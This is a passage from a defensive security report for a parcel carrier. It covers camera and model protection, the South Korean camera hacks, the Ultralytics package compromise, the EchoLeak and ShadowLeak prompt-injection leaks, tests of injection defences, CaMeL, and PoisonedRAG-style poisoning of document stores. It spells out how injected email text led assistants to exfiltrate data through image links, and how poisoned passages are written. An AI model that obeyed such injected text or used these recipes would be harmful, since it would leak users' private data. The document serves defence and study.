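where *c* is the extra time for moving data in and out, as a share of the original time. Suppose *k* is 10 and *c* is negligible. With a tenth of the work inside, an image that used to take 50 milliseconds takes 95. With everything inside it takes half a second, which is still fast enough for a gate but would be too slow for a car's camera on a motorway.

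TEEs don't necessarily protect against someone who has opened the device's case. TrustZone doesn't itself encrypt main memory, so an attacker may be able to read the memory chips directly. GuardiaNN, another design in the review, keeps sensitive data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only in memory on the processor chip. It uses separate hardware for the encryption to save time.

Obfuscation renames the parts of a model, scrambles its weights or turns the whole model into program code. It slows down a person trying to understand the file, but software can undo much of it. The tool REDLC rebuilt 18 common models from compiled programs with 99 per cent accuracy. Another tool, REOM, converted 92.6 per cent of 244 compiled phone models into a form that lets an attacker calculate which changes to an image will best fool the model. Evasion attacks using these calculations succeeded 89.03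 per cent of the time, compared with 10.23 per cent for attacks without them. The defence ModelObfuscator preserves a model's accuracy but makes the app larger.

Defences may also protect a buyer less well than published results suggest. Nayan and colleagues tested representative attacks and defences on real models and found that they didn't always perform as well as reported, and that some needed a lot of computation and power.

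The manufacturer should encrypt the model and store the key in protected hardware, since this costs little and stops the easiest thefts. A TEE makes more sense when the model itself is very valuable. Neither would reliably stop an adversarial patch from working at the gate, because the thief can still develop one by querying a purchased camera. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that none of the 44 studies set out to prevent evasion. The second sensor would therefore protect the carrier more than hiding the model better would.

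### The South Korean cameras

On 30 November 2025, South Korean police announced that they had caught four people who had hacked about 120,000 internet-connected cameras (Asia Business Daily, *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold*, 2025). Yoon's *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content* (2025) lists 63,000, 70,000, 15,000 and 136 cameras for the four suspects. These add up to about 148,000, more than the announced total, perhaps because some suspects hacked the same cameras. Police did not believe the four had worked together (Financial News, *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked*, 2025).

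The suspects exploited default and easily guessed passwords, according to NDTV's *Over 1.2 Lakh CCTVs Hacked In South Korea For Sexual Content Creation*. They targeted cheap cameras, including some in private rooms, karaoke rooms, a Pilates studio and a clinic. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk*, also blames loose rules.

Two of the suspects made 545 and 648 videos from the footage and sold them to a foreign website for virtual currency. One earned 35 million won ($23,800) and the other 18 million won (about $12,200). TechCentral.ie reports that these two supplied more than 60 per cent of the illegal content uploaded to the site in the past year.

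Together, the two hackers broke into 133,000 cameras and earned about 27 cents per camera. They couldn't have made money at that rate by spending much time on each one, so the attack was probably profitable only because software could try the same few passwords on a huge number of cameras. The number of cameras is a poor measure of the harm to any one person, since a single recording from a bedroom or a clinic can do lasting damage.

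Police also arrested three people suspected of buying and viewing the videos, and worked with other countries to close the website and find its operator. CyberMaterial's *120000 cameras hacked in south korea* (2025) reports that officers visited or notified victims at 58 locations, explained how to change passwords and helped to delete or block footage. Even if some locations had several cameras, 58 is very few compared with the 120,000 cameras hacked. The police also advised all owners to change their passwords immediately and regularly, but this only helps if owners hear the advice and know how to follow it.

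The hackers did not need to fool an AI model, and they could have done the same to cameras without one. An intruder with the password to the depot's camera could see when the guards leave, turn the camera off before a theft or, if the software allows it, signal the gate controller to open the gate.

### The Ultralytics compromise

Attackers can also reach a vision system through the software its manufacturer uses. Ultralytics publishes a popular free Python package that finds objects in images using a family of models called YOLO. A camera manufacturer could use the package to train a model that recognises vans.

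In December 2024, attackers proposed a change to the package's public code and hid commands in the name of its branch, the separate copy of the code that holds the change. An automated process at GitHub ran the commands, which let the attackers put malicious files into a cache that Ultralytics used to build its releases. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 then reached PyPI with a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Ultralytics removed both, but two days later the attackers published two more, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. PyPI traced this second round to a publishing token that Ultralytics had not revoked.

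The malware took computing time and electricity from people who installed the package. It did not rely on deceiving an image model, so patch-resistant training would not have stopped it. A different program on a manufacturer's training computer could have copied customers' photographs or altered the model before the manufacturer sent it to thousands of cameras.

### Protecting the device

A unique password for each camera would have blocked the method that worked in South Korea. Eight random lower-case letters and digits give 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. At ten guesses a second, an attacker would need more than 4,000 years on average to find one camera's password, and that password wouldn't work on the others. The password has to be random, because if the factory calculates it from the serial number, an attacker who works out the rule can calculate it too. The carrier should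 also store the passwords securely, because anyone who obtained an employee's spreadsheet of them could open every gate.

Secure boot checks the camera's software each time the camera starts. The manufacturer permanently stores a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in the processor. The processor uses it to check the signature on the first program, which checks the operating system, which checks the application. If a signature is wrong, the camera doesn't start normally. This stops a thief from taking a camera down, installing altered software and putting the camera back.

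The check should also cover the model file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, an attack that added hidden behaviour to models inside apps and succeeded in 54 of 116 apps. An intruder could replace the van recogniser with a version that opens for a particular sticker. Secure boot would detect the replaced file at the next start, but it doesn't keep the model secret or stop someone who logs in with a valid password.

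With signed updates, the camera applies the same check to new software before installing it. The camera should also refuse old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall genuine software with a known flaw. The signature wouldn't help if the manufacturer had trained its model on a computer with a poisoned package, because the manufacturer could then have unknowingly signed an altered model.

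Network separation limits which machines can reach the cameras. The carrier can put the cameras on a separate network and allow connections only to the recorder, the gate controller and the manufacturer's update server. Employees who want to watch from elsewhere connect through a virtual private network, which requires its own login. Nobody on the public internet could then try passwords on the cameras, even if the carrier had forgotten to change one. Separation also makes it harder for an intruder who has taken over a camera to reach the claims system.

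Somebody can unplug the network cable from a camera outside the fence and connect it to a laptop. The network should reject unknown devices, and the gate controller should accept commands only from cameras whose identity it can verify. An intruder may also control a genuine camera. The radio tag described earlier helps in that case too, provided that a separate reader sends its result straight to the gate controller.

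### European law and the ETSI standard

The carrier can't add secure boot to a finished camera, so it relies on the protections manufacturers build in. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes some of these protections compulsory in stages for connected products sold in the EU.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, including the carrier's current cameras if they fall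 within the law's scope.

Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also protect products against unauthorised access, list their main software components and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. Cameras that reached the market before that date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, so a camera bought in early 2027 could stay on the gate for a decade without having to meet these requirements.

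Wireless cameras have had to meet separate EU security requirements for radio equipment since August 2025, so some rules already apply before December 2027.

ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for consumer devices, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its best-known rule bans universal default passwords. Once a device has left its factory state, each password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user. The manufacturer must also publish a way to report vulnerabilities, say how long it will supply updates, and make the device check that updates delivered over a network are genuine. The device must communicate securely, protect stored keys and close unused network connections. The standard only recommends secure boot, so a camera can comply without it.

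The standard covers consumer products, which may not include a depot camera, but the carrier can still write the standard's rules into its purchase contract. The contract should also require secure boot and a fixed number of years of updates. The password rule addresses the weakness that exposed the South Korean cameras. No rule in either document would have stopped the Ultralytics attackers from publishing a malicious version, but a complete list of components would let a manufacturer quickly check whether it had used that version.

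## EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant disclose data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that they could extract internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

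In Copilot, a vendor runs the model, as in the carrier's system A, and a search adds company documents to the prompt, as in system C.

### How the data got out

Suppose someone outside the carrier sends such an email to a claims manager who uses Copilot. The mail system's filters look for spam and malicious attachments, so they let this one through because it contains only text. Microsoft's search software then indexes the text, which makes it available to Copilot, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains.

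Days later, the manager asks Copilot about a contract. The search selects both the contract and the attacker's email, which, like the one Aim's researchers wrote, is designed to match many different questions. According to Microsoft, Copilot can search only what the user has permission to read, but that rule doesn't help here because the email is in the manager's own mailbox.

Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. Ravia (2025), in the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says that few good collections of real injections exist for training such a classifier, and that an injection can have any subject, tone or language.

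The model now had the question, the contract and the email in one prompt. It followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer. The system allowed an email from outside the company to direct the model to internal documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program without privileges that gets a privileged program to open files for it.

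Two safeguards remained. The first was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The answer could therefore include an image at an outside address, with the stolen data as part of that address. Browsers load images automatically, so the browser would send the data as soon as the answer appeared. The second safeguard was the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images. The list excluded the attacker's address but included a Microsoft service that could relay the request. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on the published accounts, the user would have seen nothing worse than a broken image.

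### Severity and repair

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows where they differ. Both rate exploitability at 3.9, because the attack works over a network and needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft rates the impact at 4.7 and the database rates it at 3.6. Microsoft also judged that the flaw crossed a security boundary, and for such flaws the scoring system multiplies the total by 1.08:

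1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3, compared with 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5.

The two scores therefore reflect different judgements of the same facts, and Microsoft judged its own product more harshly.

Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before then.

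Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it noted that attackers could automate the attack. Customers mostly have to rely on Microsoft's statement, because most of the evidence would be on servers that Microsoft runs.

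There have been other flaws like EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The researchers who discovered it reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. The request that sent the data came from the vendor's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers might have seen nothing. In October 2025 another disclosure flaw in Copilot, this one in Word, also scored 9.3, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).

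Companies also use injected instructions for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one of these buttons gave the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

### Instructions and data in one input

Microsoft could repair the link filter and the list of approved addresses, because both were ordinary software with identifiable gaps. The model's willingness to follow the email is harder to repair. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and it chooses each token from a probability distribution:

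P(next token | *s*, *q*, *d*, answer so far).

Here *s* is the system prompt, *q* the user's question and *d* the retrieved text. The model receives all of them as one sequence of tokens. An application can put a marker before *d*, but the marker is only more tokens. Training can make the model much more likely to follow *s* and *q* than *d*, but it can't reduce the influence of *d* to zero without making retrieval pointless. Microsoft (2025) also says that any text is included in the input because it may influence the output.

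Programmers solved the similar problem of SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it should never treat as a command. Software also can't check an email against a strict format the way it can check a date or a postcode.

The consequences depend on who writes the hostile text. A customer who uses direct injection against system A has access only to what their own session can reach. In indirect injection, the attacker's text enters somebody else's session, and the attack runs with that person's permissions. The text can also come from another program's output or, as the tests with printed signs showed, from a picture.

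### The three conditions for data theft

EchoLeak was possible because Copilot read untrusted content, had access to private data and had a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops an attacker from stealing data, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

Microsoft could have removed the untrusted content by keeping email from outside senders out of Copilot's searches. Reddy and Gujral suggest using only internal sources by default and adding external ones when the user asks for them. The carrier can't do this in system C, because most claims arrive by email from outside.

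An assistant could remove the private data by handling each outside email in a separate session that contains nothing else. An injection could still spoil the summary, but the attacker could steal only their own text. System C needs the contract as well as the email, so the carrier can't remove private data completely, but it can limit each search to the relevant claim and the contract that covers it. An injected email could then expose one file instead of thousands.

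Blocking the routes by which data can leave is the defence that restricts system C the least. If the claims handler's screen shows answers as plain text, with no images or clickable links, and the model has no tool that sends anything, an injection cannot send data out. With these restrictions, EchoLeak would only have shown a contract's details to a manager who was entitled to see them.

The carrier has to find every way data can leave, though. A list of approved addresses is only as safe as the services on it, as EchoLeak showed. The model's tools are also a risk, even if they don't send text. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether a tool ran learns one bit. A random eight-character password of the kind recommended for the cameras contains about 41 bits, so 42 such signals would be enough to reveal it.

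Even if data has no way to leave the system, an email containing injected instructions could still get a false claim paid. A person therefore has to approve the payment, preferably after reading the original documents and not just the assistant's summary. Microsoft uses the same control in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user has to send it.

### Retrieval and permissions, not training

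Microsoft hosts pretrained models for Copilot and says it doesn't train them on customers' data. Customers hadn't fine-tuned the model either, so EchoLeak didn't depend on poisoned training data, stolen weights or any other risk that fine-tuning adds. A better-trained model might have ignored the email, but retrieval brought it into the prompt. The user's permissions determined how much could leak, so the same email would have exposed far more through a finance director's account than through a van driver's.

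Administrators can reduce that exposure by restricting access to shared sites and labelling sensitive files. These measures wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, but they would have reduced the amount of data an attacker could steal. Most of the work is correcting permissions that were already too broad before the company had an AI assistant.

System A could leak much less data, because each prompt concerns only one customer. Third-party text can still enter the prompt, for example in a delivery note that the sender typed, but an injection in that note could leak only that customer's tracking record and conversation. If the carrier connected the assistant to its customer database or let it redirect parcels, the same model from the same vendor could leak other customers' data or send a parcel to a thief.

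### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Most products that detect injections are probabilistic, so buying one would probably not give the carrier the guarantee that comes from showing only plain text.

Microsoft developed Spotlighting, a probabilistic method. The application marks outside text by adding a random delimiter, putting a special character between words, or encoding all of the text, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in text marked this way. Other probabilistic methods train the model to resist injections or use a classifier to check input before it reaches the model.

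Developers usually test such defences with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Software proposed an attack, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. The table shows results for some of the others.

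| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
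| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign. The original tests had measured resistance to old attacks, which does not reliably predict resistance to new ones. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

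These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one largely under its original conditions. Their attackers also had a lot of computing power and could see how confident the classifiers were. Someone who emails the carrier gets no such feedback from system C. But an attacker who targets a product like Copilot can buy a subscription and practise on a private account, as a thief can practise on a purchased camera.

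Combining classifiers helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If three classifiers each missed 10 per cent of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would pass all three. But an adaptive attacker searches for text that all three miss, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of classifiers too. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A low success rate per attempt may not be enough to protect the assistant. By the same formula as for false traffic signs, an attacker who sends 100 emails, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block a near-copy, but attackers can easily vary the wording.

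### Separating control from data

Some newer designs try to make injections harmless even if the model can't recognise them. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and others introduced in 2025, one model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a claims handler asks an assistant to summarise a claimant's latest email and send the summary to the handler's manager. The first model is given only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the summary to the manager. The second model reads the email and writes the summary, but can't use any tools. If the email contains an instruction to send the file to another address, that instruction can't add a step to the program, though it could still make the summary wrong.

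CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a policy before it uses a tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain one such policy, which attaches a list of permitted readers to all data. If a summary *z* draws on a contract *x* and an email *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

and the system may send *z* only to people on that list. If only the claims department may read the contract, only the claims department can receive the summary, even though the claimant wrote the email.

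This protection is limited when a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a document, because whoever wrote the document then controls what the assistant does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks on a task of this type succeeded when CaMeL was rerun without its policy checks. With the checks on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three assistants, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked them to send a co-worker a summary of data on job applicants. An instruction planted in the database made the system email the data to an outsider as well. The first two assistants treated the planted text as data, but it became part of a request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The researchers extended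 CaMeL to keep instructions and untrusted data separate when one assistant calls another. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate copies and never with the extended version.

### The cost in completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. Completion falls because a plan written in advance can't easily adapt to what the documents contain, and because policy checks sometimes block legitimate actions. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran AgentDojo tasks with newly generated attacks and measured both the loss in task completion and the protection against attacks.

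| Model | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini, the newest of the three models, failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while the other two failed more than half. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and likewise found that their extended version tended to cause fewer such failures in more capable models.

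Newer models also resist injections better without any defence, though the improvement is uneven. In the same tests, attacks on undefended models succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 but 16.5 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a later model. Both are small, cheap models, so the results may not apply to their makers' largest ones.

With a defence that only changed the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini completed 80.7 per cent of its tasks and attacks succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time. That is nearly as safe as CaMeL and far more useful, which a buyer could reasonably count against CaMeL. But the attacks in *AutoDojo* were not the strongest possible. On three of the five undefended models, they succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed attacks. The prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also looked good until somebody attacked them seriously. CaMeL's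 protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is also unfair to such designs because it counts a task as failed if a policy blocks an action, even though companies that use undefended agents often have a person approve every consequential action. The researchers also count approvals. On AgentDojo, a basic system that tracks data in this way needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent that asked every time, while completing as many tasks. Their own design, Prudentia, needed up to 1.9 times fewer than an earlier system from Microsoft.

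Prudentia avoids some of these approvals by letting the user declare a document trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This only works if the user sees all the text the model will receive. An attacker can hide text by making it white on a white background, so the approval screen should show the document's full plain text.

The carrier doesn't need a design like CaMeL as long as system C only shows plain-text answers to a handler who makes the decision. It would need one if the assistant could send letters or make payments, because text written by a claimant could then start an action that nobody had checked.

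## Poisoned and leaking document stores

If system C only shows plain text to a claims handler, a hostile email can't make it send data out or start a payment, but can still make its answer wrong. A claimant could write that the carrier always refunds the full value of wet parcels. That sentence contains no instruction to the model, yet the assistant might repeat it and the handler might believe it. The document store can also leak information to staff, because it holds contracts and emails that some of them aren't allowed to read.

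### How a search ranks documents

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the question "Do we owe compensation for a wet parcel?" had the embedding *q* = (4, 3). The length of *q* is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A contract clause on water damage has the embedding (12, 5), with length 13, so its cosine similarity to the question is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or 0.969.

| Text in the store | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
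|---|---|---|
| Contract clause on water damage | (12, 5) | 0.969 |
| Old email about a wet parcel | (3, 4) | 0.960 |
| Contract clause on late delivery | (5, 12) | 0.862 |
| Email about an uncollected parcel | (0, 1) | 0.600 |

If the system retrieves the top two, the model receives the water-damage clause and the old email. If a claimant then sends an email whose embedding is (15, 8), its similarity is 84/85, or 0.988, so it ranks first and displaces the old email. A second email like it would displace the clause too, and the model would receive only the claimant's version.

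Some systems rank by the dot product *q · d* without dividing by the vectors' lengths. This favors long vectors, so the late-delivery clause (56) would rank above the old email (24). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the ranking works the same way.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this weakness into a systematic attack. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. A planted text has to meet two conditions: the search must retrieve it, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. The researchers therefore build each text from two parts,

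*P* = *S* followed by *I*,

where *S* gets the text through the search and *I* persuades the model.

An attacker who knows nothing about the search uses the question itself as *S*, because few other texts are as similar to the question. For *I*, the attacker asks a language model for about 30 words that support the false answer, then checks that a model reading only those words gives that answer, and tries again if it doesn't. Finding words that worked took fewer than three attempts on average. An attacker who has the embedding model's weights can also adjust *S* word by word to make it more similar to the question.

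The researchers attacked 100 questions from each of three public collections. They planted five texts per question, and the search returned five texts. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model.

| Collection | Genuine texts in the store | Success without the embedding model's weights | Success with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
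| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

With seven other models, the attack made without the weights succeeded 88 to 98 per cent of the time. A large store gave little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few texts close to the question. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack worked for 95 per cent of the target questions from Natural Questions. It was also hard to notice, because the texts planted without the weights changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

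Both conditions were necessary. When the researchers planted only the question, the search always found it, but the model gave the false answer 3 per cent of the time. When they planted only the persuasive part, the search found 48 per cent of the texts and the attack succeeded for 69 per cent of the Natural Questions targets.

The success rates are high partly because the attacker planted as many texts as the search returned. On Natural Questions, about 96 per cent of the retrieved texts were planted, so the experiment mostly measured whether a model repeats a claim that no other text contradicts. The questions also had short factual answers, which are easier to replace than a judgement about a contract.

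Zou and colleagues tried several defences. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97 to 87 per cent. Removing exact duplicates did nothing, because the five planted texts differed. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, failed to separate planted texts from genuine ones, because a language model had written much of the planted text. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five worked better, but the attack still succeeded for 41 per cent of the HotpotQA questions, even though only about a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted.

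### Who can write to the store

The attacker in these tests can't read the store or question the assistant, but can add a few texts to the store. Whether that is realistic depends on where the documents come from.

Poisoning a public wiki is clearly feasible. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Poisoning a company's internal wiki takes an employee or a stolen account, though often any employee's account will do. Ticket queues and claims mailboxes are designed to accept documents from outsiders, so a claimant needs only an email address to add poisoned text. A closed archive of signed contracts is much harder to poison, because the attacker has to compromise the people or software that add files to it. Even there, customers' lawyers may have written some of the text.

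The attacker also has to guess the question. A claimant knows roughly what the handler will ask about the claim, and rewording the question has only a small effect, which suggests that a rough guess is often enough. An attacker may also be able to use photographs, if system C indexes them, since *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists attacks that plant images as well as text.

### Attacks with fewer texts

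In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the attacker plant only one text per question. They pointed out that PoisonedRAG works best when planted texts outnumber correct ones. With a single text, the simpler version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 52 to 83 per cent of the time on four older GPT models. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time.

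In a CorruptRAG attack, the attacker writes a text that repeats the question, attributes the correct answer to many outdated sources, and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. This makes the genuine passages look outdated. A claimant could do the same by quoting the carrier's real compensation limit and calling it last year's rule.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model check texts for signs of an attack. It caught 95 per cent of planted texts that contained explicit instructions but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean texts. The carrier would be better off without this filter against CorruptRAG, because it flags clean texts at twice the rate of planted ones.

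*ToxicRAG* (2026) sets the same limit of one document per question. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports a success rate above 90 per cent with 100 planted texts targeting about 2,000 questions, or about one text for every 20 questions. An attacker who can't guess the exact question could use this method to cover many likely ones.

### Tests on more realistic systems

Other work suggests that published success rates overstate the danger from ready-made attacks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacks worked well on standard question collections but much less well on expanded versions.

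In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added two steps that most earlier tests had left out. Their system splits documents into chunks, and a reranker then chooses among the chunks that the search found. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a passage together, which is slower but more precise than comparing embeddings.

To measure the effect of chunking, the researchers compare a planted document's best chunk with the whole document:

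signal retention = max over chunks *c* of *s*(*q*, *c*) / *s*(*q*, *D*),

where *s* is the similarity to the question *q* and *D* is the whole document. They estimate that a chunk needs a value of about 0.7 to get past the reranker reliably. With chunks of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, PoisonedRAG's median was 0.32. In the full system, with GPT-4o answering Natural Questions, its success rate fell from 88 to 13 per cent.

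Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems. It makes each passage self-contained, tries different chunk boundaries, and tests the text against a reranker of the same type as the target's. This attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the same setting. Against four published defences, it still succeeded 65 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the collection. A reranker is therefore worth having against copied attacks, but it doesn't stop an attacker who prepares for it.

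Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found a similar pattern with hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keywords:

score = *α* × (embedding similarity) + (1 − *α*) × (keyword score).

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and *α* sets their relative weight. His attack uses a pair of documents. An ordinary embedding search retrieved both in 19 of 50 attempts, while hybrid search never did. When he optimised the documents for both scores, hybrid search retrieved them in 20 to 44 per cent of attempts, although he ran that test on a store of 2,000 documents instead of 67,941. Hybrid search would probably do little against the simplest form of PoisonedRAG, because a text that begins with the question contains all the question's keywords.

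Thornton also gave poisoned documents directly to five language models. GPT-5.3 passed on the attacker's advice in 7 of 15 tests, and Llama 4 did so in 14. The advice was openly dangerous, such as switching off login checks, so safety training could help a model detect it. A false rule about wet parcels would be much harder to detect this way.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence against planted passages that offers a guarantee. It splits the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a planted passage can affect only one of these answers. It then combines the answers. The certified patch defence for cameras uses the same idea.

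Suppose the search returns ten passages and the model answers from each one separately. If two are planted, they control at most two answers. If six of the others support the correct answer, it wins by six votes to two, whatever the planted texts contain. Free-text answers are harder to combine because the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha". RobustRAG has special methods for this.

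The guarantee fails when too few genuine passages contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. In system C, a compensation limit may appear in only one clause, so two planted emails would outvote it. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of planted passages, and a claimant can send as many emails as they like.

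RobustRAG also takes more computing time, since ten passages in separate groups need ten answers instead of one. It suits encyclopaedic facts better than claims, because it can't easily handle a question that depends on two documents together, such as whether the damage described in an email falls under an exclusion in the contract.

### Recording where documents come from

The carrier can protect System C better by using provenance, a record of who wrote each document, when, and how it reached the store. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the search score. If the carrier added 0.05 to the score of every signed contract, the clause on water damage would score 1.019 and rank above the planted email, which scores 0.988.

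The email would still reach the model in second place, so the carrier should also run two separate searches, one of contracts only to find the rule and one of the claimant's emails to find the facts of the case. The prompt and the handler's screen would label each passage with its source. A planted email could still misdescribe the damage, as claimants have always been able to do, but it would be much harder to mistake for a contract.

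The labels have to be based on how a document arrived, not on its text. CorruptRAG works because an attacker can write in a document that it is the latest and most reliable source. A message from the claims mailbox should keep the label "outside email" even if its text describes it as a revised contract.

A filter after the search can be a second check. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes one based on the observation that genuine texts tend to discuss a subject broadly, while planted texts overlap closely with the question and the attacker's chosen answer. Such a filter may flag a short contract clause, so the carrier would need to try it on its own documents first.

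### Searches that ignore permissions

A document store can also leak without an attacker. The indexing software needs an account that can read every document. If the search uses the same account and doesn't check who is asking, every user can search everything. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a working system that leaked one customer's documents to another.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three common ways to add permissions. The first stores access labels with each chunk and searches only the chunks the user may read. Most vector databases support this, but a policy change can require relabeling a great many chunks. If the carrier moves a contract with 200 chunks to another department, the old permissions apply until the software has updated all 200.

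The second approach keeps restricted documents in a separate store. This gives the strongest separation, but documents shared by several groups need several copies. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that a vector that ten roles can read may have to be stored ten times.

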